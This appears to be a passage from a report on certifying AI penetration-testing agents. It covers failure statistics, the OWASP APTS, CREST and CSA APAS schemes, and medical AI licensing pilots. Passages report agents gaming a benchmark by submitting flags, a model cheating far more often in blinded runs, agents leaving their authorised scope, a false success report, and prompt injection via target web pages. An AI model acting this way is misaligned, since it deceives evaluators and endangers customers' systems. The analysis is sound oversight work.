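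Copies of an agent can also fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies do one job each per night, with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, about one night in ten will have a failure, and nearly always only one. But suppose all the customers install a new version of some popular software on the same day, and every copy mishandles it. The same average rate could then come from 9,999 nights without a failure, or about 27 years, followed by one night with 1,000 failures.

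About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a real example of misconduct across many copies. Those agents could communicate, so communication, a shared flaw, or both could explain why so many joined.

### Why exam trials are worth less than their number

Suppose that 5 percent of customers' networks have a feature that always makes an agent leave its scope, such as a password that also opens a supplier's machine. A thousand trials on a thousand randomly chosen networks would almost certainly reveal the problem. But an examiner is more likely to build 20 networks and run 50 trials on each. There is then a 36 percent chance that none of the 20 has the feature, in which case all 1,000 trials would miss the problem.

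Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent trials such a set is worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number on each network, and r is the correlation between results on the same network. With 1,000 trials on 20 networks, the figures are:

| Correlation within a network | Effective trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
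|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

More trials on the same networks add little information. At a correlation of 0.5, a million trials on these 20 networks would be only as informative as 40 independent ones. The examiner would have to estimate the correlation from tests in which the agent sometimes failed, because in a clean record every result is the same.

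Even independent trials can miss rare conditions. If one customer in 1,000 has old equipment that crashes whenever an agent scans it, the agent has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 randomly chosen jobs without encountering any. An exam network may contain no such equipment.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous conditions arise by chance. A criminal who has already broken into a customer's network might want the agent to cause damage or overlook the break-in. With access to the same agent, the criminal could privately try thousands of misleading files on it until one worked. The criminal could then put that file on every network they attack, even though it would almost never turn up in random testing.

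### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, which could be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, so seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

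Developers can instead fix each flaw as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last flaw that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A program that handles one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. A penetration testing agent is closer to this exception than an aircraft's controls are, since an examiner can run many copies at once and 1 in 10,000 is a much looser target. Running 29,956 trials, with 1,000 copies at once, would cost about $5 million and take 19 days at the median cost and time of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest range. Someone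 would also have to check each run for harm. Building enough different networks would be even harder, because that one range took AISI five months.

Butler and Finelli also examine a common safeguard, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version gets one answer in a million wrong, and the system needs an answer every second. The chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't.

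Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that tests could never establish independence at the required level, because shared failures could be common enough to cause harm but still too rare to observe.

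An operator might use a second AI model to check an agent's actions. Suppose the agent attempts something dangerous in 1 job out of 1,000 and the checker misses 1 percent of dangerous actions. If the two models' mistakes are independent, harm will occur in 1 job out of 100,000. But if the checker misses half of the dangerous actions this agent attempts, the rate will be 1 in 2,000. Knight and Leveson studied programs written by people, so their result doesn't show how often AI models share mistakes, but two models trained on much the same text may well share some.

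### How far a self-driving car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

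Kalra and Paddock estimated that a developer would need about 11 billion miles of driving, or 500 years with its test fleet, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that self-driving cars with a death rate 20 percent below the human one were safer. Crashes are more common than deaths, so testing the crash rate takes far less driving. A million or two miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers report crashing. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and they recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

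Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has enough miles to answer some of these questions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports peer-reviewed results for 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo has since applied the same methods to the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven by June 2026. The cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 percent less frequent than for human drivers.

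Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines* by reading crash descriptions and judging which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. The mileage came from Waymo, because companies don't have to publish it. Driving at safer times doesn't seem to explain the difference either. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that the cars drove disproportionately late at night and in dense areas, when and where people crash more. After adjusting for this, the study still found 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

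This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured people less often than human drivers on the same kinds of street, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the human crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, we would expect only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none in that period, but cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same record. Waymo says its mileage is still too small for a statistical test of deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

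Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but they assumed a system that doesn't change. Waymo combines results from many versions of its software and hardware, and its staff advise the cars remotely in unusual situations. The record is therefore evidence about the company's whole operation over several years, but only indirectly about the next version it installs. The record also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new places or other companies.

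The problem is worse when the developer updates the agent every two weeks, because even an operator running 10,000 jobs a week would get only 20,000 results on each version.

### Ways round the problem

An authority can get by with fewer trials if it is willing to assume something about the agent or its work.

One option is to count near misses, which are more common than serious harm. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, written after Kalra and Paddock's report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since a hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year. He reasoned that driverless cars would still have seat belts and air bags, so a crash would be no more likely to be fatal. In a reply with the same title, Thomas (2016) added that the cars would have to drive in the same conditions as human drivers, and as often.

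Estimating serious harm from near misses assumes that near misses turn into harm at a known rate, but that rate can vary. About 2 percent of Waymo's injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with about 6 percent for human drivers. That difference favours Waymo, but another system could have fewer crashes and more deaths. For a penetration testing agent, an examiner might count the attempts to enter a forbidden machine in which a firewall stopped the agent. If 1 in 100 such attempts would otherwise cause serious harm, 299 trials without an attempt would support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of serious harm per trial. If 1 in 10 would, the same trials would support a limit of only 1 in 1,000.

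An authority can also take into account what it knew before the trials. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes its author's earlier work with colleagues, which approached Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way because nobody would put a car on the road without earlier reasons to think it safe. Suppose an agent is either safe, with a failure rate of one in a million, or unsafe, with a rate of 1 in 1,000. An authority that initially sees a 10 percent chance that the agent is unsafe would lower that to 4 percent after 1,000 clean trials. One that starts at 50 percent would still be at 27 percent. The post likewise warns that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. For a new AI model, that earlier confidence may rest on how its predecessors behaved, and the new model may behave differently.

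Testing an agent under dangerous conditions takes fewer trials than testing it on randomly chosen jobs. If a dangerous condition arises in 1 job out of 1,000, then 299 trials under that condition without a failure are enough to conclude that it causes at most about 1 failure in 100,000 jobs. Reaching the same limit with randomly chosen jobs would take about 300,000 trials. But testing under dangerous conditions works only if the examiner knows which conditions are dangerous and how common they are, and if the agent doesn't behave better because the situation looks like a test.

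Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations only covered crashes that human drivers had caused or failed to avoid, they could not reveal a new kind of crash that only the software would cause.

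Engineers can sometimes prove that a system cannot do certain things, which no number of trials can show. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Nobody is likely to prove that a large AI model will always respect its scope, but it is much easier to prove that a simple filter sends the model's traffic only to authorised addresses. The proof assumes that the list of addresses is right and that the filter is the only way out. The second assumption may fail in a penetration test, because an agent that takes over an authorised server could use that server's own connection to reach the supplier's machine.

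Finally, the operator can restrict irreversible actions. An agent might read configuration files freely but need a person's approval to delete data or restart a server that controls hospital equipment. If approvers stopped 90 percent of the harmful actions, the 100 failures in a million jobs would fall to 10. This assumes that the operator can tell in advance which actions are irreversible, and that approvers still read requests carefully after thousands of harmless ones. Backups can also help by restoring lost or damaged data, but they can't undo a leak of patient records.

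Limiting the number of jobs an agent may do also reduces the harm from a bad licensing decision, and the authority could raise that limit as the agent's record grows. If it allowed 1,000 more jobs after 1,000 without a failure, an agent whose failure rate was at the upper bound of 0.3 percent would cause about three failures before the next review, provided the new jobs were like the old ones and no shared trigger made copies of the agent fail together.

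## What do the schemes for certifying autonomous penetration testers require?

No scheme yet certifies that an AI agent is safe to run on a customer's network. Three organisations came close in 2026. OWASP, a software security non-profit, listed what a platform needs in order to test safely, but lets vendors assess themselves. CREST began accrediting firms that use AI in their penetration tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation, wrote detailed rules for certifying individual configurations of an agent, but nobody can issue a certificate under them yet. Dave Mound has also proposed AI-PTAF, a method for scoring AI penetration testers.

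### What OWASP asks of a platform

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), or APTS, has 173 requirements in eight domains. They apply to the whole platform, including the software around the model and the people who operate it.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | Check each action against the scope before taking it |
| Safety controls | 20 | Provide a kill switch |
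| Human oversight | 19 | Have a person decide before any irreversible action |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | Adjust the platform's autonomy after an incident |
| Auditability | 20 | Keep the audit trail separate from the agent |
| Manipulation resistance | 23 | Reject false claims of authority |
| Supply chain trust | 22 | Disclose the underlying AI model |
| Reporting | 15 | Disclose the rate of false reports |

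A platform can meet the standard at one of three tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, meant to ensure that the platform stays in scope, stops at once when told to and leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85 more, including most of the rules about changes to the model. Tier 3 is for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous platforms, and adds the last 16. Of those, 13 are labelled "should" rather than "must", including the one on whether an independent party can reproduce the platform's findings.

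APTS also defines four levels of autonomy, which the critical blog post *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* explains. At level 1, a person chooses every action, and the tool carries out one technique and stops. At level 2, the tool can combine several steps but needs approval before it moves from surveying a target to attacking it. At level 3, it can complete an attack within limits that people approved beforehand. At level 4, it runs campaigns against many targets, finds new ones and changes its strategy, while people review summaries. A vendor can't claim level 4 without meeting Tier 3.

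The levels resemble the stages of graduated driver licensing, but no authority decides when a platform may move up. According to the overview in OWASP's *APTS*, the standard has no certification body, required outside audit or fee, and vendors may assess their own platforms. A vendor's announcement that it meets Tier 2 is therefore a self-description rather than a certification. Customers can still use the standard by writing its requirements into a contract and asking for evidence on each one.

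Version 0.1.0 of APTS came out in April 2026. In November, OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* project page still listed that version and classed the project as an "Incubator", OWASP's category for early work.

### Can an agent with a fixed scope discover new targets?

*Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* argues that APTS contradicts itself. One requirement is "immutable" scope enforcement, which even a compromised agent could not change, but a level 4 platform is also supposed to discover new targets and add them to the test.

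Most of the contradiction disappears if the rules separate discovering a machine from having permission to attack it. Suppose a hospital authorises tests on a block of 256 addresses, and the agent finds a forgotten server at one of them. That server was in scope from the start, even if the hospital didn't know about it. If the agent then finds a connection to a supplier's server, the platform should block any attack on that server and ask the hospital. The hospital, not the agent, decides whether to add it to the scope, and the supplier must agree.

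Other requirements in APTS fit this reading. They call for checking before each action, renewing the scope regularly, and asking a person whenever the platform can't determine whether a target is in scope. Immutable enforcement is a "must" at every tier, while adjusting the scope during a test is only a "should" at Tier 3, so a vendor that can't reconcile the two should give up the adjustment.

The objection is stronger when a customer describes the scope in words, such as "everything our company owns", because someone then has to decide who owns each machine the agent finds. That can be hard for rented cloud servers, whose addresses may pass to someone else within days. The scope is not fixed in practice if the platform lets the agent decide. A platform can have a person decide instead, but it may then have to wait until morning for an answer and lose some of the speed that made an agent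 attractive.

The blog post is also right that APTS does little about agents finding different flaws each time they run. It is less reliable when it says the standard has nothing on where customers' data goes when an outside company runs the model, because APTS has a requirement on data residency, although only as a "should".

### CREST accredits firms

CREST opened applications for its accreditation on 28 July 2026. The accreditation has two parts, according to CREST's announcement (Simpson, 2026). A new section of CREST's general requirements for companies covers how a firm governs and oversees its use of AI, and an annex to its penetration testing standard covers the use of AI in the tests. According to CREST's *AI Hub*, the annex provides assurance that firms use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way".

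The accreditation is optional, and nobody held it at launch (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). The first ten firms, including Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC and Packetlabs, had it by 3 September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

CREST accredits firms rather than agents. ImmuniWeb (2026) says that CREST assessed its AI technology as well as its people and processes, so the assessors may look at the agents a firm uses, but the accreditation doesn't show how well any agent performs. The ten firms also work in different ways. ImmuniWeb has promoted its own AI testing technology since 2019, while Packetlabs reports that 95 percent of its testing is manual and that its testers directly supervise any AI they use (Kucinic, *What CREST’s New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*).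 A customer who sees that both firms are accredited learns that each has acceptable rules for using AI, but not how much of the work an agent does or how often it makes mistakes.

CREST's accreditation adds a way to punish firms. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that the accreditation comes under the body's existing complaints and disciplinary processes, which voluntary promises about AI do not. A firm, unlike an agent, can lose an accreditation that brings in work. CREST has disciplined a large member, after the exam leak at NCC Group.

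Discipline depends on someone noticing a problem and complaining. A customer will notice if an agent crashes its booking system, but is much less likely to notice if the agent missed a serious flaw or briefly entered a supplier's machine without damaging it. CREST would learn about such cases only if the firm kept good records and somebody outside the firm read them.

CREST has since started a separate accreditation for firms that test the security of other companies' AI systems. The first four firms received it in November, according to *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026). The accreditation does not address the use of AI agents as testers.

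### What one APAS certificate would cover

Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), published on 4 November, is the only one of the three to set out a full certification of agents. Its main question is whether an auditor or customer can rely on the results of an autonomous test. An evaluator independent of the vendor would examine one configuration under one set of conditions and write the outcome as a string of codes. One of the standard's own examples describes a fully autonomous test:

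APAS BB-T2C / X3-C4-Q4 / E3 [P-022] {R3}

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BB | Black-box test: the agent gets no source code or inside knowledge of the system's design |
| T2C | The test should produce evidence for a compliance audit |
| X3 | Nobody helps the agent with the analysis during the test |
| C4 | People only oversee the agent until the auditor or customer reviews its results |
| Q4 | An auditor can use the results without the vendor interpreting or editing them |
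| E3 | The test crosses a security boundary, for example from an office network to a payment system |
| [P-022] | A separate profile lists the agent's tools, passwords, reach and limits |
| {R3} | The results can replace part of a required penetration test, if the auditor and the audit rules allow it |

A certificate would cover only the exact combination of codes in its string. An agent certified for black-box tests would not be certified for tests with source code, and one certified to work alone would not be certified to work with people. The seven codes other than the profile can combine in 6,480 ways. APAS rules out more than half of these as inconsistent, but a vendor could still afford to have only a few of the rest evaluated, so customers will often want a combination that nobody has evaluated.

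This precision avoids the mistake of certifying a model by name, but it could confuse buyers, who may see "APAS" in an advertisement and read no further. To try to prevent this, APAS requires vendors to display a plain-language sentence as prominently as the string wherever they use the string in public.

Evaluators would report on seven aspects of quality, including coverage, the validity of findings and the agent's resistance to manipulation. They would not be allowed to combine these into one score, so an agent could not make up for invented findings with excellent coverage. The OSCP, by contrast, adds up points from different parts of the exam. Any scoring method, including AI-PTAF, needs a rule on whether strength in one area can offset a dangerous weakness in another.

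### Checking the results

An agent that measures its own coverage can look thorough even when it has surveyed the network badly. If it finds only 40 of a network's 100 machines and tests all 40, it has full coverage by its own count but has missed 60 percent of the network. For its stronger claims, APAS requires the evaluator to measure coverage against an independent list of what there was to test. The customer's inventory alone is not enough, because customers forget machines too. The evaluator has to direct the search for what belongs on the list or use a separate discovery tool. Anything on the list that the agent didn't test normally counts against its coverage.

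The list shows where the agent looked but not how thoroughly. An agent could send one request to each of the 100 machines and miss every serious flaw. APAS requires a description of how deeply the agent tested each area and forbids coverage percentages until a further document defines how to calculate them.

A finding counts as confirmed only if someone can establish it without relying on the agent's account. Normally the evaluator follows recorded steps on the target and sees the flaw directly. A second AI model inside the product may review the agent's report, but its agreement doesn't count as confirmation. Requiring independent confirmation would have caught ARTEMIS's false report of a successful login on the university network. If repeating an attack would be dangerous, the evaluator can accept evidence saved during the original attack, as long as the agent did not have sole control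 over how it was collected.

The evaluator must also publish the share of reports that are unsupported, distinguishing nonexistent flaws from real ones whose seriousness the agent exaggerated. Customers would probably want both figures before buying.

Because agents find different flaws from run to run, a vendor could run one several times and report whatever looks best. For its stronger claims, APAS requires the number of runs and the rule for combining them to be fixed in advance. The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of finding a certain flaw in each of three independent runs:

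| Rule for counting the flaw as found | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any run finds it | 94% |
| At least two runs find it | 65% |
| All three runs find it | 22% |

All three figures describe the same agent. A vendor that could choose the rule afterwards would choose the first for real flaws and the last for false reports. APAS also requires the evidence to include the result of every run and a measure of how much the runs differ. One measure it suggests, the Jaccard index, divides the number of findings two runs share by the number of distinct findings across both. If each run has eight findings and they share six, the index is 6/10, or 0.6.

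The same variation makes it risky to let an agent check whether a customer has repaired a flaw, because the agent may miss a flaw that is still there. Under APAS, a retest must repeat the recorded steps that demonstrated the flaw, and an agent's failure to find the flaw again does not count as evidence that it is gone. A report with no findings must also explain what the agent tested and what it left out.

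### Checking the agent's conduct

A claim under APAS is invalid if the agent leaves the authorised scope, however valuable the resulting discovery. For agents that work alone, the platform must also detect and block attempts to leave the scope, not just record them. At the end of a job, the operator has to account for every login, tunnel or other means of access the agent created, because a criminal could use anything left behind.

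The stop test is one of the most practical clauses. The evaluator must send a real stop instruction through each channel, from the person with authority to the point where the agent's activity ends, and record whether it worked. It is not enough to show that a stop button exists or that the signal carries a valid signature. The mechanism must work outside the agent's decision-making, and the agent must suspend its attack if it loses contact with its human overseers.

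APAS requires at least one successful stop per channel. If stops failed at random, this would be very weak evidence, because the calculation used for clean records gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the failure rate after one success in one trial. A stop mechanism that works once will usually work again under the same conditions, so a single test is stronger evidence than that. But the conditions that matter most are the unusual ones, such as several sub-agents working at once on an overloaded network. The vendor also declares its own maximum stopping time, and the core standard sets no limit on it.

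To prevent cheating, APAS requires isolated scoring. The evaluator must also work out the result independently, because a result submitted by the agent invalidates the claim. Under this rule, OpenAI's agents could not have earned marks on ExploitGym just by submitting flags.

Evaluators must also test whether outsiders can manipulate the agent. A web page on the target network might contain text saying that the agent now has permission to attack a production database. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For the stronger claims, the evaluator has to try such attacks rather than rely on the vendor's description of its defences.

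Finally, evaluators must compare runs that the agent knows are tests with blinded ones, because there is evidence that some models notice tests and behave differently in them. They compare how much of the network the agent covers and whether it stays in scope, refuses targets outside it and invents findings. If the results differ materially, APAS requires evaluators to disclose the difference and limit the grade the agent can receive.

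The number of runs determines how small a difference the comparison can detect. If an agent cheated in 34 percent of blinded runs and 7 percent of labelled ones, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on one task, about 35 runs of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it left its scope in 2 percent of blinded runs and 0.5 percent of labelled ones, the evaluator would need about 860 of each for the same chance. Those runs would cost about $290,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest range. APAS leaves the procedure to a later document, so nobody knows yet whether evaluators will do enough runs to detect smaller differences.

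### When a claim lapses

Under APAS, a claim applies only to the configuration that the evaluator examined. A new model version or a change to the set of tools invalidates the claim until the evaluator attests the new configuration. The same is true of extra training, a change of instructions or a change in the agent's memory if it alters how the agent makes decisions. The rule applies even if the agent made the change itself. Stronger claims also need an expiry or renewal date.

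The condition about decisions will cause disputes. Without new tests, it is hard to tell whether adding one sentence to the agent's instructions changed its decisions, and the vendor has a reason not to run those tests.

Frequent updates would also make certificates short-lived. If a vendor updated its agent every two weeks and each evaluation took one week, customers using the latest version would have a certified agent only half the time.

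APTS has a similar rule about material changes to the underlying model and requires new tests of the safety controls after updates. Both requirements apply only from Tier 2, so a vendor could meet Tier 1 and then replace the model without a new attestation of the platform.

### No certificates and no promise of safety

Nobody can issue an APAS certificate until the Cloud Security Alliance or another steward publishes three more documents. One would describe how evaluators should run and score the tests, another would set requirements for each kind of test, and the third would define the format of the results. None existed when the core standard came out. The thresholds are also missing, including how many runs an evaluator must do and how large a difference in blinded runs counts as material.

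Even a complete APAS would not license an agent in the sense used here. The standard states that it does not certify an agent's safety, containment or resistance to misuse, and it forbids vendors from presenting a certificate as assurance that an agent is fit to deploy. According to APAS, APTS covers whether a platform can be trusted to operate, while APAS covers whether the platform's results can be relied on. An authority would want both answers, and would then have to decide whether to grant permission.

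The table compares the three schemes on the main weaknesses of human exams.

| | APTS | CREST's accreditation | APAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A platform | A firm and its use of AI | One configuration under stated conditions |
| Who assesses it | Anyone, including the vendor | CREST | An independent evaluator |
| Does a pass predict good work? | Vendors disclose error rates and coverage | The focus is on governance, not agents' results | Evaluators confirm findings and measure coverage independently |
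| Safe conduct | Scope checks, a kill switch, human approval | Professional supervision, complaints and discipline | Stop tests; leaving the scope voids the claim |
| Gaming the assessment | Little protection if vendors assess themselves | Independent assessment | Isolated scoring, runs fixed in advance, blinded runs |
| Changes over time | New attestation after material model changes, from Tier 2 | Belongs to the firm, not to a version of an agent | Lapses after material changes; expiry dates for stronger claims |
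| Issued so far | No certificates, as there is no certifying body | First ten firms accredited by September 2026 | None |

None of the schemes yet has evidence that agents or firms that meet its requirements do better or safer work than those that don't. APAS could eventually help produce some. It certifies a configuration, and also allows a separate statement that a particular job used a certified configuration under the same or narrower conditions. Researchers could collect records of these jobs, check them for missed flaws and damage, and compare what they find with the evaluators' results. They would also need records from agents that failed the evaluation, or they would face the same range restriction as studies of licensed doctors.

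### Vendors wrote much of the rules

*Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* reports that the project leads, technical reviewers and named contributors of APTS all worked for Astra when APTS launched. Astra sells autonomous penetration testing and recommends APTS to customers as a standard for choosing vendors. The post suggests that the highest tier might happen to match features Astra already has, and that 173 requirements could be too many for small competitors, but it offers no evidence that Astra intended this. The project accepts outside contributions, and its page listed 14 contributors in November.

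All four lead authors named in APAS work for Terra Security, which also sells AI penetration testing and has joined the Cloud Security Alliance. Vendors have good reasons to take part, since they know how their agents fail, but they also benefit from rules that their own products can pass and their competitors' can't. For example, requiring a particular kind of log might cost a company that already keeps one much less than it costs its competitors.

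APAS includes rules to limit vendors' influence over the standard. An organisation independent of any single vendor must look after it, no vendor or group of affiliated vendors may control its content, and everyone involved in decisions must disclose conflicts of interest. APAS also says that nobody may call a standard "neutral" if a company in the market wrote or controls it. Its own named lead authors all come from one vendor, so by that test it can hardly claim to be neutral yet. The rules will matter most when someone writes the missing documents, because those will set the thresholds that decide which products pass.

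Sims reports in *CREST introduces inaugural AI additions to cyber security standards* that CREST developed its requirements with an industry working group. This spreads influence over many firms, but they may share an interest in requirements that most of them can already meet. Customers and the owners of neighbouring systems, who would suffer from a careless agent, have less reason to spend months in such a group.

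### How much autonomy do firms allow?

Few firms seem to let AI attack customers' systems on its own, at least in the most sensitive tests. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes CREST research published in November on threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target an organisation. CREST surveyed 26 providers and held two industry discussions, focusing on financial services. About 81 percent of the providers used AI beyond experiments, most often for assessment and reporting.

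None of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about autonomy allowed AI to run tests on its own, though one commercial provider did. Even if the 11 were a random sample, the true share of regulated providers that allow it could be as high as 24 percent, by the same calculation as for an agent's clean record. The result also may not apply to routine tests of websites or small company networks, where a mistake would usually do less damage. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, an earlier study of the wider industry, found that 47 percent of organisations used AI for reporting and 44 percent for vulnerability scanning, but neither task requires the AI to attack anything.

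Providers seem at least as concerned about data as about autonomy. In the November survey, 92 percent said a firm needs a customer's explicit approval before sending the customer's information to an outside AI service, and 62 percent said it needs such approval for autonomous testing. The difference may partly reflect current practice, since many firms already have to decide whether to share data, while autonomous attacks are still rare.

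Keeping a person in charge can also make a test less realistic. A real attacker doesn't wait for approval, so a test that pauses before every risky step gives the customer's security team more time to notice it. The customer might then overestimate how well it would cope with a real attack. CREST's researchers recommend that testers record such changes to the test conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions. An agent licensed only for supervised work could therefore be safer to use but give a less accurate picture of the customer's defences.

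## What has been proposed for AI in other dangerous work?

Utah and California already let AI systems do dangerous work, granting permission in stages and keeping the power to withdraw it. In Utah an AI system helps renew prescriptions, and in California driverless cars carry passengers. Researchers have also proposed licensing medical AI the way doctors are licensed, and certifying how independently an agent may act. Most new AI laws and bills cover models or products rather than agents doing particular tasks.

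### Medical AI with a doctor's licence

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman and colleagues propose licensing generative AI much as American states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises the scheme. An AI system would first have to pass an exam for each competence its developer claims. It would then work under supervision in an accredited health system, like a junior doctor in residency. The licence would state which functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.

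Each hospital could set narrower limits than the licence and switch the system off if its results fell below a threshold. Every year the system would retake updated exams, and a licensing board would review its clinical performance. The board could put it on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such software as a medical device. That process works best for a tool with one manufacturer and one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative system can do many tasks, and one company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins. Bressman and colleagues would keep the FDA's pre-launch assessment, partly so that developers don't have to apply to 50 state authorities. The licence would add supervised practice and a way to discipline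 the system afterwards.

The supervised period is probably the most valuable part. Bean's study of medical chatbots found that models could do well on written cases and still fail to help the people using them. A residency with real patients could reveal that failure. The yearly exam would add less if developers updated their systems every few weeks, unless an update also triggered a retest.

### Utah's prescription trial

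In October 2025, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI for 12 months to renew prescriptions. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners such as apixaban. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change an old one or handle controlled substances.

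A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. The agreement reduces doctors' checks in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
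| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Two hundred and fifty patients spread over 192 drugs is about 1.3 patients per drug, so the AI could have reached stage 2 without renewing some of the drugs. The state later tightened the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

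Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all from stage 1. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 31 percent of the AI's refusals overly cautious.

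The 97 percent figure is generous because the second doctor saw only the disagreements, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the AI and the first doctor both missed a dangerous drug interaction, the second doctor never saw the case. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic, although an independent evaluation has begun, according to slides from the State of Utah. Agreement with doctors may also be a low standard, since doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, according to Doctronic's own proposal.

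About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even if none of the 250 patients in stage 1 came to serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be about 1.2 percent, or about 0.24 percent if there were also none in stage 2.

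Stage 3 would be slow to detect a rare problem. If the AI made 10,000 renewals a month and 10 were harmful, a random review of 5 percent would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one harmful renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the earlier results would then come from a different configuration.

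The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set numerical pass marks for a second company, Legion Health. Legion's AI passes the first stage if doctors agree with it on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, and the second if they agree on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short if Utah measured it the same way. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would have about a 13 percent chance of passing the first stage by luck.

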